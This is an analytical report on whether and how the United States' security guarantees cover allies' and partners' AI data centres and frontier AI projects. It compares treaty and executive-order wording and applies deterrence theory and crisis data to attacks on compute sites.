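# Extended Deterrence for Allies' AI Data Centres and Frontier AI Projects

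## What it means to protect an ally's AI computing

Extended deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack on another state, either by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack fail. The United States has done this for its allies in Europe and East Asia since the early Cold War, with nuclear weapons as the last resort. The practice developed around territory, such as the inner German border and the line across Korea. It now also has to deal with artificial intelligence (AI), because US companies build large AI data centres in other countries and some governments there want AI projects of their own. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

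The patron is the state that offers protection, in practice nearly always the United States. The host is the state where a data centre is located. Some hosts, such as Germany and Japan, are allies, meaning they have a mutual defence treaty with the patron. Others are partners, which have some lesser arrangement. The distinction matters more here than in most discussions of deterrence because the agreements on frontier AI data centres that President Trump announced in May 2025 were with two partners, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

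### What a data centre holds

Compute usually means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. During training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, using a huge body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights). Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, put the largest training clusters at over 100,000 chips and expect that a single training run will soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city.

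Inference runs faster for users when the chips are near them, so a company that serves customers in the Gulf or Europe has a technical reason to build there. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, so a training cluster abroad is more of a choice, and a patron can more easily say no to it. The two kinds of work overlap, though, because developers also use a lot of inference in their research, and Brookings counts that inference as part of frontier development.

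The damage from an attack also depends on what the site is used for. If a missile disables an inference site, customers lose service until the operator moves them elsewhere, if it has spare chips. Losing a training cluster could delay the next model until the developer finds another cluster of that size, and there may not be one.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to value a 100-megawatt AI data centre at roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life, with nearly $200 million a month in revenue once it starts running at full capacity. The paper calls its conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. It also describes a site of that size as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, so the figure is low for the sites that would worry a defence planner most.

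A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. A rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, and some of the larger data centres use up to five million gallons of water a day. The power lines, substations and cooling plant that make the site easy to identify are also its weak points. An attacker who disables the transformers, generators or cooling can take the whole cluster offline without attacking the chips.

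AI computing is also slow to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These rough medians leave out early land permits and planning, and the UAE figure does not include any delay from the war with Iran.

Unlike territory, a data centre loses its importance quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a page kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. If that pace held for four years, a quarter's sales would carry about forty times the computing power they carry now. A guarantee for a particular building would then cover something minor unless the owner kept refilling it with new chips, so the value of guaranteeing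 a site depends on future deliveries.

### Where the compute is

Most AI computing is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest count, from October 2026: the United States has received 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, counting Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including US allies and partners. The US share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research.

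An older estimate, from Epoch AI, is still in circulation. It found that in May 2025 the US held about 75% of the performance of the world's clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, and China held 15%. The difference between this 75% and the later 72% is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier figure comes from a list of known clusters and the later one from customs and production records of where chips went. The list also has gaps, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used it, treats its Chinese entries as lower bounds.

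Allies have a small share of the world's AI computing power. The European Union has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single cluster in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. India, which is at most a partner rather than an ally, has 1.6% of world compute, according to the Indian news site ABP Live.

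For now, a patron could lose every chip abroad and keep most of its computing capacity, which is a reason to doubt that it would fight for them. But total capacity is growing so fast that the amount abroad can grow even while its share shrinks, and the share might start to rise too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed of construction matters more to a company's returns than electricity prices or taxes. In their model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition makes such a delay plausible, as some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centres.

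A data centre in one country may be owned by a company from a second and used by customers in a third. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, regardless of where it was located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many customers reach these systems remotely through cloud services.

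### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker after an attack, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. The United States uses both to protect South Korea. It threatens nuclear retaliation, and since 2017 it has also kept THAAD interceptors there to shoot down North Korean missiles. Punishment depends on the attacker believing that the patron would carry out its threat, whereas denial depends much more on whether the equipment works.

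Abandonment is the ally's fear that the patron will not defend it against an attack. France built its own nuclear weapons partly because its leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities for French ones. Entrapment is the patron's fear that an ally will drag it into a war it does not want. In 1958, when China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, US officers drew up plans for nuclear strikes while Washington worried that Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, was trying to pull it into a war with the mainland. With data centres, the host also has reason to fear the patron's wars. Iran hit the Amazon sites in retaliation for an attack by the United States and Israel.

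A tripwire is a small presence of the patron's people or property whose loss would push the patron to respond. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but it served as a tripwire because a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and no president could easily have failed to respond to that. A data centre exposes a great deal of American property to attack, but fairly few Americans.

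Decoupling means separating an ally's security from its patron's, so that an enemy can attack the ally while the patron stays out. West European governments feared this in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed new nuclear missiles that could reach them but not the United States.

### Three things a patron might protect

"Protecting an ally's AI" can mean at least three commitments, which differ in whom an attack would hurt and why anyone would launch one.

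The patron's own companies run data centres abroad. These look like the easiest case for protection, since the property is American and the models inside often are too. The owners also have a motive to ask for help, because many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. But much of the damage from the March 2026 strikes fell on others. The Amazon sites carried services for banks and payment platforms, whose customers had nothing to do with frontier AI.

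The host may also have its own computing, meaning chips that a local company or government has bought and operates. The European Commission's plan for "AI Gigafactories" aims to create more of this, though construction had not begun more than a year after the announcement. An attack on such a site is an attack on the host, much like an attack on a power station, and a treaty ally would naturally look to its existing guarantee for protection. The patron has a smaller direct stake, because its companies would lose little and its lead in AI might even grow.

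A frontier project, an effort to build models at or near the most capable level in the world, is a more unusual thing to guarantee than a data centre. It consists of researchers, methods, weights and access to compute, and the compute may be rented in a third country. An enemy could cripple it without firing at the host's territory. Iran wanted to punish and frighten, whereas a rival that sabotaged a frontier project might be trying to stop the host from ever having the finished model, which is the logic of the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The patron may also be unsure whether it wants its ally to succeed.

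Real sites will mix these. An American company may own the building, rent half of it to the host's government and let a national AI laboratory train there. If a guarantee names only the building, it is unclear whether the laboratory's work is covered, so drafters need to know who owns the chips, who operates them and whose model is running.

### Four dangers

Missile and drone attacks are the closest to the threats extended deterrence was designed for. They are visible, and the victim can usually identify the attacker within hours or days. Defending against them is difficult because of the cost. Air defences, reinforced buildings and jammers exist, but Brookings doubts that they reliably protect against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or strikes on the power supply outside the site.

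Cyberattacks include sabotage of the software and control systems, and covert access that lets an intruder watch or manipulate the models. The victim may not discover an attack for months, or may never be sure who did it. Threats of punishment are much weaker when the attacker expects to stay anonymous, so deterrence has to rely mainly on denial.

Theft is different because the data centre keeps running. Thieves want the model weights, training data or software, all of which they can copy. Chips can go missing too. Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle, and Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. States have spied on each other's communications for decades without treating it as an act of war, and a defence guarantee seems unlikely to change that.

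A rival can use coercion without attacking the site, by pressing the host to shut American companies out. The Modern War Institute article gives the example of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore where US and Chinese firms have both built heavily. The article considers a Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but says that in a wider war Beijing could use diplomatic pressure to deny US firms their data centres, or to cut the data flowing to Singapore, which gives the US military logistical support. A patron's guarantee might help the host to refuse. Extended deterrence does not help when the host itself threatens access to the site to win an unrelated dispute with the patron, so contracts and limits on what goes abroad are needed to deal with that risk.

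### The order of decisions

A government considering such a commitment does best to start with what it has already promised, because an old treaty may cover data centres that its signatories never imagined. It then has to judge whether an adversary would believe the promise, and the 2026 attacks in the Gulf are the nearest thing to a test so far. Those answers affect what to place abroad, since a site can attract an attack as well as deter one, and what security conditions to require of the host in return for chips. Defending the sites takes air defence as well as cyber and insider security, which are funded and staffed separately from it.

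An ally's own frontier project calls for a separate, harder decision. The closest precedent is the 1958 agreement under which the United States and Britain began exchanging nuclear weapons information and materials. A patron that shares with one ally must decide what to tell the others, who may conclude that they are on their own. The patron and the host also have to agree, before any attack, on how they would respond to one.

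## Finding out what has already been promised

Most US defence treaties cover an ally's territory, including any data centres on it. Some newer documents mention infrastructure or AI directly but oblige no one to defend anything. Searching these texts for "data centre" therefore reveals very little. The important terms are the kind of attack that triggers the promise, where it has to happen, what the patron must then do, and how easily the patron can withdraw.

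### Treaties that cover territory

The strongest promise is Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, in which NATO members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". The treaty covers an American company's data centre near Frankfurt just as it covers a German-owned factory, because both are on German territory.

Each ally must then take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", which gives it wide discretion. The Brussels Treaty, which Britain, France and the Benelux countries had signed a year earlier, obliged them to give "all the military and other aid" in their power, and the United States did not want to go that far. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their help included sending radar planes to patrol American skies. An ally could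 respond to the destruction of a data centre with air defences, sanctions or spare computing capacity and still claim to have met its obligation.

The article also requires the allies to agree that an armed attack has happened, according to CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*. NATO decides by consensus, so one reluctant member could delay a joint finding, but the others could still help on their own.

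Article 6 limits Article 5 to attacks on the members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and members' forces in and around those areas. The Gulf is outside these limits, so an attack on an American data centre in Abu Dhabi would not trigger Article 5, even though the United States is a member.

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026 calls the allies' commitment to Article 5 "ironclad". It also announces a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", a shared computing system for the allies' armed forces, but does not mention commercial data centres. If that cloud ends up running in commercial data centres, an attack on one that hosts it would be an attack on the alliance's military system, and would be harder to dismiss as a private company's loss.

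NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. In 2021 the allies added that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*. The word "cumulative" is useful for data centres because an intruder may do damage in many small steps. But the allies decide case by case, and Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, wanted the threshold to stay "purposefully vague". A paper held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University defends this vagueness because attackers who don't know where the threshold is have reason to stay well below it. That is a fair argument about deterrence, but hosts and data centre owners don't know where the threshold is either, and they have to plan and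 buy insurance. Stealing a model's weights would be hard to describe as an armed attack under any of this wording.

Article V of the 1960 US–Japan treaty has a narrower reach, covering an armed attack on either country in the territories that Japan administers. According to Taiwan News's summary, each country recognises that such an attack would endanger its own peace and safety, and would act to meet the danger in line with its constitution. The article does not mention using armed force, so its wording is looser than that of NATO's Article 5. American governments have added statements, including one in 2019 that the US would defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, "including conventional and nuclear".

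That pledge comes from the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it, the two countries' foreign and defence ministers also agreed that a cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V of the treaty, and that they would decide each case in close consultation. They emphasised "as a matter of priority" that each nation is responsible for building the capabilities to protect its own networks and critical infrastructure. Japan may therefore receive American help after a very serious cyberattack, but it remains responsible for the everyday protection of its data centres.

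The Japan Times (2019) called this the first such guarantee in any of America's bilateral alliances. It warned, however, that the guarantee would mean little until the two governments clarified it, because international law has no agreed definition of an armed attack in cyberspace. The National Security Archive points to an earlier guarantee, from 2011, when the United States and Australia agreed to extend the ANZUS treaty, their defence pact, in a similar way.

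The US–South Korea treaty of 1953 works much like the Japanese one. Under Article III, each country recognises that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area, on territory under its administrative control, would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act to meet the common danger through its constitutional processes. The US Senate attached an understanding that this duty arises only if the armed attack is external. A North Korean missile strike on a data centre near Seoul would meet that condition, whoever owned the chips, but sabotage by an employee with no proven foreign link would not.

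All three treaties require a year's notice from a member that wants to leave. Since 2023 US law has also barred a president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

### The Qatar order

The American promise that comes closest to naming a data centre is the White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*. This executive order, a president's instruction to the US government, is dated 29 September 2025, about three weeks after Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha. Some accounts date it to October because the Federal Register (2025) printed it on 6 October.

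The order treats an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to America's peace and security. The United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary. The Secretary of War must also maintain joint contingency planning with Qatar, a duty that does not appear in the text of the North Atlantic Treaty.

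It is less clear what the words "critical infrastructure" add, because the order does not define them. A strike on a data centre in Doha is already an attack on Qatari territory. The phrase could matter for infrastructure outside the territory, such as gas platforms far offshore, and for cyberattacks, which may do serious harm without anyone crossing a border. Even then the attack must be "armed", which leaves open the old question of when a cyberattack qualifies. The protected infrastructure is also that "of the State of Qatar", and a lawyer could argue about whether this includes servers that belong to an American company. Ownership would not matter after a missile strike, because the strike would be an attack on Qatari territory anyway, but it might matter after a cyberattack.

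The order's wording is broader than a treaty's, but it has much weaker legal backing. The Senate never voted on it. *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president can easily reverse it. The order's last section rules out any right enforceable against the United States in court, so neither Qatar nor a company with a damaged site could sue under it. AP's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) found it "unclear just what weight the pledge will carry".

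In *Qatar Welcomes the Signing of the U.S. President's Executive Order* (2025), Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the wording about infrastructure and called the order an important step in the defence partnership. It did not claim that Qatar now had a defence treaty.

### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Saudi Arabia had wanted a NATO-style treaty ratified by the US Congress. In November 2025 it got a Strategic Defense Agreement that appeared to fall short of that, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the agreement "fortifies deterrence across the Middle East". It lists easier access for American defence firms, Saudi money to cover some US costs, and a Saudi affirmation that the United States is the kingdom's primary strategic partner. Saudi Gazette (2025) adds joint deterrence efforts,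 readiness and advanced weapons. Neither account mentions a duty to respond if someone attacks Saudi Arabia. Because both accounts are celebratory, the omission is fairly strong evidence that the agreement contains no such duty, but anyone relying on it should check its text.

The two governments also signed a memorandum on AI that day, which gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The memorandum is a promise about who may obtain the technology, and the White House lists it separately from the defence agreement without connecting the two.

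Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. This status makes a country eligible for benefits in defence trade and security cooperation, which DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia's designation as a major non-NATO ally* (2025) explains for exporters. Daily Sabah notes that the status brings no security commitment.

The UAE has more US defence partnership titles than any other Gulf state. The UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation* lists a 1994 defence cooperation agreement, updated in 2019; recognition as a Major Security Partner in 2021 and as a Major Defense Partner in 2024; and a 2025 letter of intent to build a "comprehensive" version of that partnership. The 1994 agreement provides for joint training, the storage of American military equipment in the UAE and the transfer of advanced weapons.

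President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024). The status allows for "unprecedented cooperation through joint training, exercises, and military-to-military collaboration". RUSI's *Defence and Connectivity* notes that the statement gave no further details, and that India has held the same status since 2016. The status does not commit the United States to fight for either country.

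Elsewhere, the statement goes further. Biden "strongly affirmed" a US commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense" and to helping it obtain the means to defend itself. An Emirati diplomat could reasonably quote this after an attack, but it was one president's political statement, and it doesn't specify what would trigger a US response or what that response would be. Qatar received a better-worded promise, which is odd because the US and UAE plan to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, announced during Trump's visit in 2025.

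### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, including minerals, energy and chips. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its founding declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports on both the declaration and a separate "AI Opportunity Statement" with 35 signatories, so the two lists are easy to confuse. The declaration's wording is soft throughout, and in the copy published by the Lithuanian government the signatories "seek", "support" and "endeavor".

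On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today reprinted it in full with the State Department's introduction. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with a footnote for participants who prefer "artificial intelligence".

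The signatories affirm that safeguarding sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". The paragraph on sensitive technology, which would include advanced chips, covers theft, illegal transfer or acquisition by hostile actors, but not physical attack. Critical infrastructure is described as infrastructure whose "disruption, degradation, hostile control" would cause significant harm, and this wording could include a physical attack.

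The definition of critical infrastructure does not name data centres, but its general phrase, "physical and digital systems and assets underpinning SI supply chains", is broad enough to include them. The examples that follow mostly concern moving goods: ports, terminals, transport, communications and logistics networks, and the computing and energy systems that these depend on. A host that wanted its AI campus covered would have a decent argument from the general phrase and a weaker one from the examples.

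Even if it won the argument, it would gain little, because the declaration contains no clause on responding to an attack, no duty to consult and no spending pledge. Its signatories "declare our common understanding" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, security hubs, and "SI security and resilience". If the signatories ever agree on how to protect data centres, they will most likely do so in that last group. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, contrasts NATO's mutual-defence treaty with Pax Silica, which it calls a "non-binding political declaration".

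The State Department describes the declaration in stronger terms than its text does. The department's introduction says the participants are "committing to protect it together", but the signatories only called protection a shared endeavour. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who runs the initiative, posted that defining these foundations together "lets us protect them together", The National reported. An earlier State Department draft letter to governments also called signing the founding declaration "a commitment", according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). The letter warned countries against also joining China's rival AI framework, so the commitment was to choose a side in technology and had nothing to do with defending anyone.

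China's answer was also about trade and technology. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The official press was sharper. Science and Technology Daily published *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) on 24 November and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* a day later. The second article accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". In this view, excluding China would raise costs and lose the signatories' companies customers. The article treats the declaration as an economic blockade and does not complain of a military guarantee. If the declaration was meant to deter attacks on data centres, there is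 no sign that Beijing took it that way.

### The commitments compared

| Host | Instrument | Binding? | Infrastructure named? | Private firm's property covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members in Europe, and Canada | North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | Yes, but each ally chooses its response | No | Yes, on covered territory; cyberattacks case by case |
| Japan | 1960 treaty, Article V, with the 2019 statement | The treaty is; the statement is political | Only in the statement, which leaves its protection to each nation | Yes, in territory Japan administers; cyberattacks case by case |
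| South Korea | 1953 treaty, Article III | Yes, for an external armed attack | No | Yes, in territory South Korea controls |
| Qatar | Executive Order 14353 | On US agencies, until a president revokes it | Yes, without a definition | Yes against a physical attack, through "territory"; unclear for cyberattacks |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement; major non-NATO ally status | No duty to defend in either government's account | Not in those accounts | No sign of it |
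| UAE | Major Defense Partner status; 2024 joint statement | No | Not in the defence passages | No |
| The ten signatories | San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes, though not data centres by name | No |

### Common misreadings

People often mistake a title for a guarantee. "Ally" is the most misleading title because diplomats use it as a compliment. When Washington eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026, the Emirati ambassador called his country "one of the most steadfast US allies" and cited its Major Defense Partner status as evidence of trust (Al Otaiba 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). None of that is false, but a company executive might wrongly conclude that the United States must defend the UAE. Japan and South Korea are also major non-NATO allies, but the US obligation to act comes from their treaties.

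A list of signatures can be similarly misleading. Of the nine countries that joined the United States in San Francisco, only Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have mutual defence treaties with it. The other five signed the same document and joined the same working groups, but an attack on a data centre in Singapore or India would not trigger a US defence treaty.

American ownership does not turn a building into American territory. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States relied partly on damage to the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned ship that sailed under another flag. The International Court of Justice held that an attack on the ship was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, a strike on Amazon's servers in the UAE is an attack on the UAE, so the UAE is the state that can ask others for help in collective self-defence.

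The preamble of the San Francisco Declaration also mentions "protecting private investment", but in a passage on economic coercion and market distortion, so the phrase gives little assurance to a company whose data centre is hit by a drone.

A country without a guarantee may still get help. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait when Iraq invaded in 1990, but it sent more than half a million troops to the region and drove the Iraqi army out.

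## Testing whether the promise would be believed

Kuwait got American help only after Iraq had occupied it. The political scientist James Fearon suggests in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that the war arguably grew out of Washington's failure to make a serious threat on Kuwait's behalf beforehand. An attacker acts on what it expects the patron to do, so help it did not foresee comes too late to deter it. A promise it believes may deter it even if the patron would not have intervened.

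### The credibility threshold

Suppose an attacker would gain G by destroying a data centre and would lose L if the patron retaliated. It thinks retaliation has a probability p. If the patron does nothing, the attacker ends up with G. If the patron retaliates, the attacker ends up with G − L. If it never attacks, it gets 0. The value it expects from attacking is each outcome multiplied by its probability:

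(1 − p) × G + p × (G − L) = G − p × L

Let G be the attacker's gain, L its loss if there is retaliation, and p the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The attack is worthwhile only if G − p × L is above zero. The credibility threshold, the lowest value of p that deters, is therefore G divided by L. With G = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 10%. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at 8% expects a net gain of 2, and one who puts it at 12% expects a net loss of 2.

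Paul Huth and Bruce Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, use a more general version of this rule. They admit that few if any leaders attach such firm numbers to their decisions, but argue that a rational leader must still make a crude estimate of the same kind. The formula is most useful for showing what would raise or lower the threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Gain from attacking | Loss if the patron retaliates | Lowest p that deters |
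|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Defences would stop half of all attacks | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| The patron would only impose sanctions | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| The attacker expects to be 40 worse off if the site survives | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The attacker is already at war with the patron | 10 | 8 | No probability is enough |

Defences help even when the promise is doubtful, because a weaker threat is enough to deter an attacker that expects to fail half the time. An attacker that fears the site itself is much harder to deter. If a rival thinks an ally's frontier project will leave it permanently behind, the patron's threat also has to outweigh what the rival expects to lose by waiting.

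L counts only the extra loss that this attack would bring, so a country that the patron is already bombing has less reason to spare the patron's data centres. Iran was in that position when it hit the Amazon sites in March 2026.

A patron can't fix a weak promise just by threatening something worse, because the chance the attacker assigns to the threat being carried out (p) usually falls as the threatened loss (L) rises. If the attacker would lose 20 from sanctions and sees an 80% chance that the patron will impose them, its expected loss is 16, which is enough to protect a site worth 10 to it. If it would lose 10,000 from a nuclear strike but puts the chance at one in two thousand, its expected loss is only 5, and even that chance seems too high for a nuclear response to an attack on a data centre. NATO faced a version of this problem when it moved from massive retaliation, the threat of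 a full nuclear response, to flexible response, which allowed for smaller steps first.

For cyberattacks, p is the chance that the patron identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If each is 50%, p is 25%. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations. Their agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. The government has more trouble producing proof that the public will accept, so an attacker can still deny responsibility, which would give a cautious president a reason to wait.

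### Deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, made the best-known remark on this subject. In its usual form, the remark is that American retaliation needs only 5% credibility to deter the Soviet Union but 95% to reassure the allies. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes the remark and disputes it. Healey also helped devise flexible response, though he later saw flaws in it, according to GBH's *Interview with Denis Healey* (1987).

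The formula explains the low figure. A 5% chance that the guarantor would respond is enough whenever the attacker would lose at least twenty times what it stood to gain, and Soviet leaders considering an invasion of West Germany had to reckon with nuclear war. The ally's figure is higher because, at 5%, an ally that was attacked would be left alone nineteen times out of twenty. The ally also cannot see the attacker's estimates of G and L, and its own territory would be at risk if those estimates were less favourable than it had hoped. Reassurance has been expensive because the United States has kept more nuclear weapons than it would need to deter an attack on its own territory alone, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Why the Allies Want Extended Deterrence to Last* (2026).

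Healey's figures may not carry over to data centres. A strike on one would probably bring sanctions or a limited military response, so the attacker's loss L might be only a few times its gain G, and deterring it could take a 30% or 50% chance of retaliation. The ally would survive the loss of a building and may be reassured by a chance well below 95%. A promise strong enough to satisfy allies may therefore not easily deter enemies, contrary to the usual lesson.

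Current US policy widens the gap. The 2026 National Defense Strategy keeps the nuclear guarantee to NATO but expects European allies to take responsibility for conventional deterrence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). An attack on a data centre would almost certainly be conventional or cyber, so deterring it would be part of the job Washington wants to hand over to them.

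### Schelling's ways of raising the probability

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, worked out in the 1960s how a patron could make an unlikely-sounding threat more believable.

A patron can make backing down politically damaging by promising publicly to defend an ally. A president who then breaks the promise will look weak at home, and other allies will doubt him. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Governments don't like doing it, and the United States wrote loopholes into its treaties after 1945, such as the one in NATO's Article 5 that lets each member decide how to respond to an attack.

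Another method is to station troops where an attack would hit them, as in West Berlin. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do there and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Glenn Snyder, another deterrence theorist, wrote in 1961 that a tripwire's purpose is to involve the outside power by something stronger than a treaty, not to reveal an attack, which would be obvious anyway.

Schelling's remaining method relies on risks that neither side fully controls. A patron may be unwilling to start a major war deliberately but willing to enter a crisis in which one could start by accident. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen that risk. Similarly, an attacker may not know what a data centre's servers are running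 or who would be in the building during a strike. If the site also handles work for the patron's armed forces, a strike meant as economic pressure could bring a military response. The attacker might put the chance of this at only a few per cent, but that is still significant when the threshold is 10%.

### Why a data centre makes a weak tripwire

Schelling's argument depends on people being killed, but destroying a hall of chips would mainly cause a financial loss, and a president who did not respond would have few or no grieving families to answer to.

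Private ownership also makes the patron's intentions harder to read. Gekker and colleagues say the US government has made no clear commitments about protecting privately owned AI systems or about the consequences of attacking them. An adversary might therefore reasonably decide that theft or sabotage is worth the risk. Participants in their project ranked a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. That judgement concerns US AI assets in general, and doubt about the patron's intentions should be greater for a site on another country's territory.

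The money spent on a site also proves little about the patron. In theory, paying a large cost in advance shows that a state is serious, because a bluffing state would not pay it. But companies build data centres for profit and would build them whether or not Washington intended to fight, so an attacker learns little from the price. The theory is in doubt even for governments' own spending. The paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that evidence that costly signals work is mixed, and that policymakers rarely cite this logic when they send them.

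Insurance and replacement further weaken the pressure to retaliate. If an insurer compensates the owner, there is less reason to risk pilots over the loss. Owners without war cover, who include some of the most influential companies in America, would have more reason to lobby the White House. But it's hard to know what they would ask for, since a company with ten other sites within missile range might prefer a ceasefire to retaliation.

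Unlike an occupation, a strike also leaves no territory to take back. Iraq held Kuwait for months, and an American army could retake it. A burnt-out data centre can only be rebuilt, and retaliation does not speed that up. The patron's reason to respond is then to protect the next site, which is real but easier to postpone.

### What the crisis data show

Huth and Russett tested their theory on 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, tried to deter the attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Formal alliances, nuclear weapons and the defender's record of firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference. Where deterrence failed, defenders were more willing to go to war for allies and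 for states of military value.

*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) extended the work to 58 cases and found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

The result about economic ties is the best statistical support for the hope that AI investment might itself deter attacks, but it is fairly thin. Huth and Russett used trade to measure economic ties, whereas a data centre is an investment, often by a company whose customers are elsewhere. They also say that their measures of economic and political ties are among those that least closely match the concepts they are meant to measure.

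Huth and Russett counted 34 of the 58 cases as successes, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same data and accepted only 10 cases as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which at most two had succeeded. They required evidence that the attacker had meant to attack and the defender to defend, while Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour such as troop movements and public threats.

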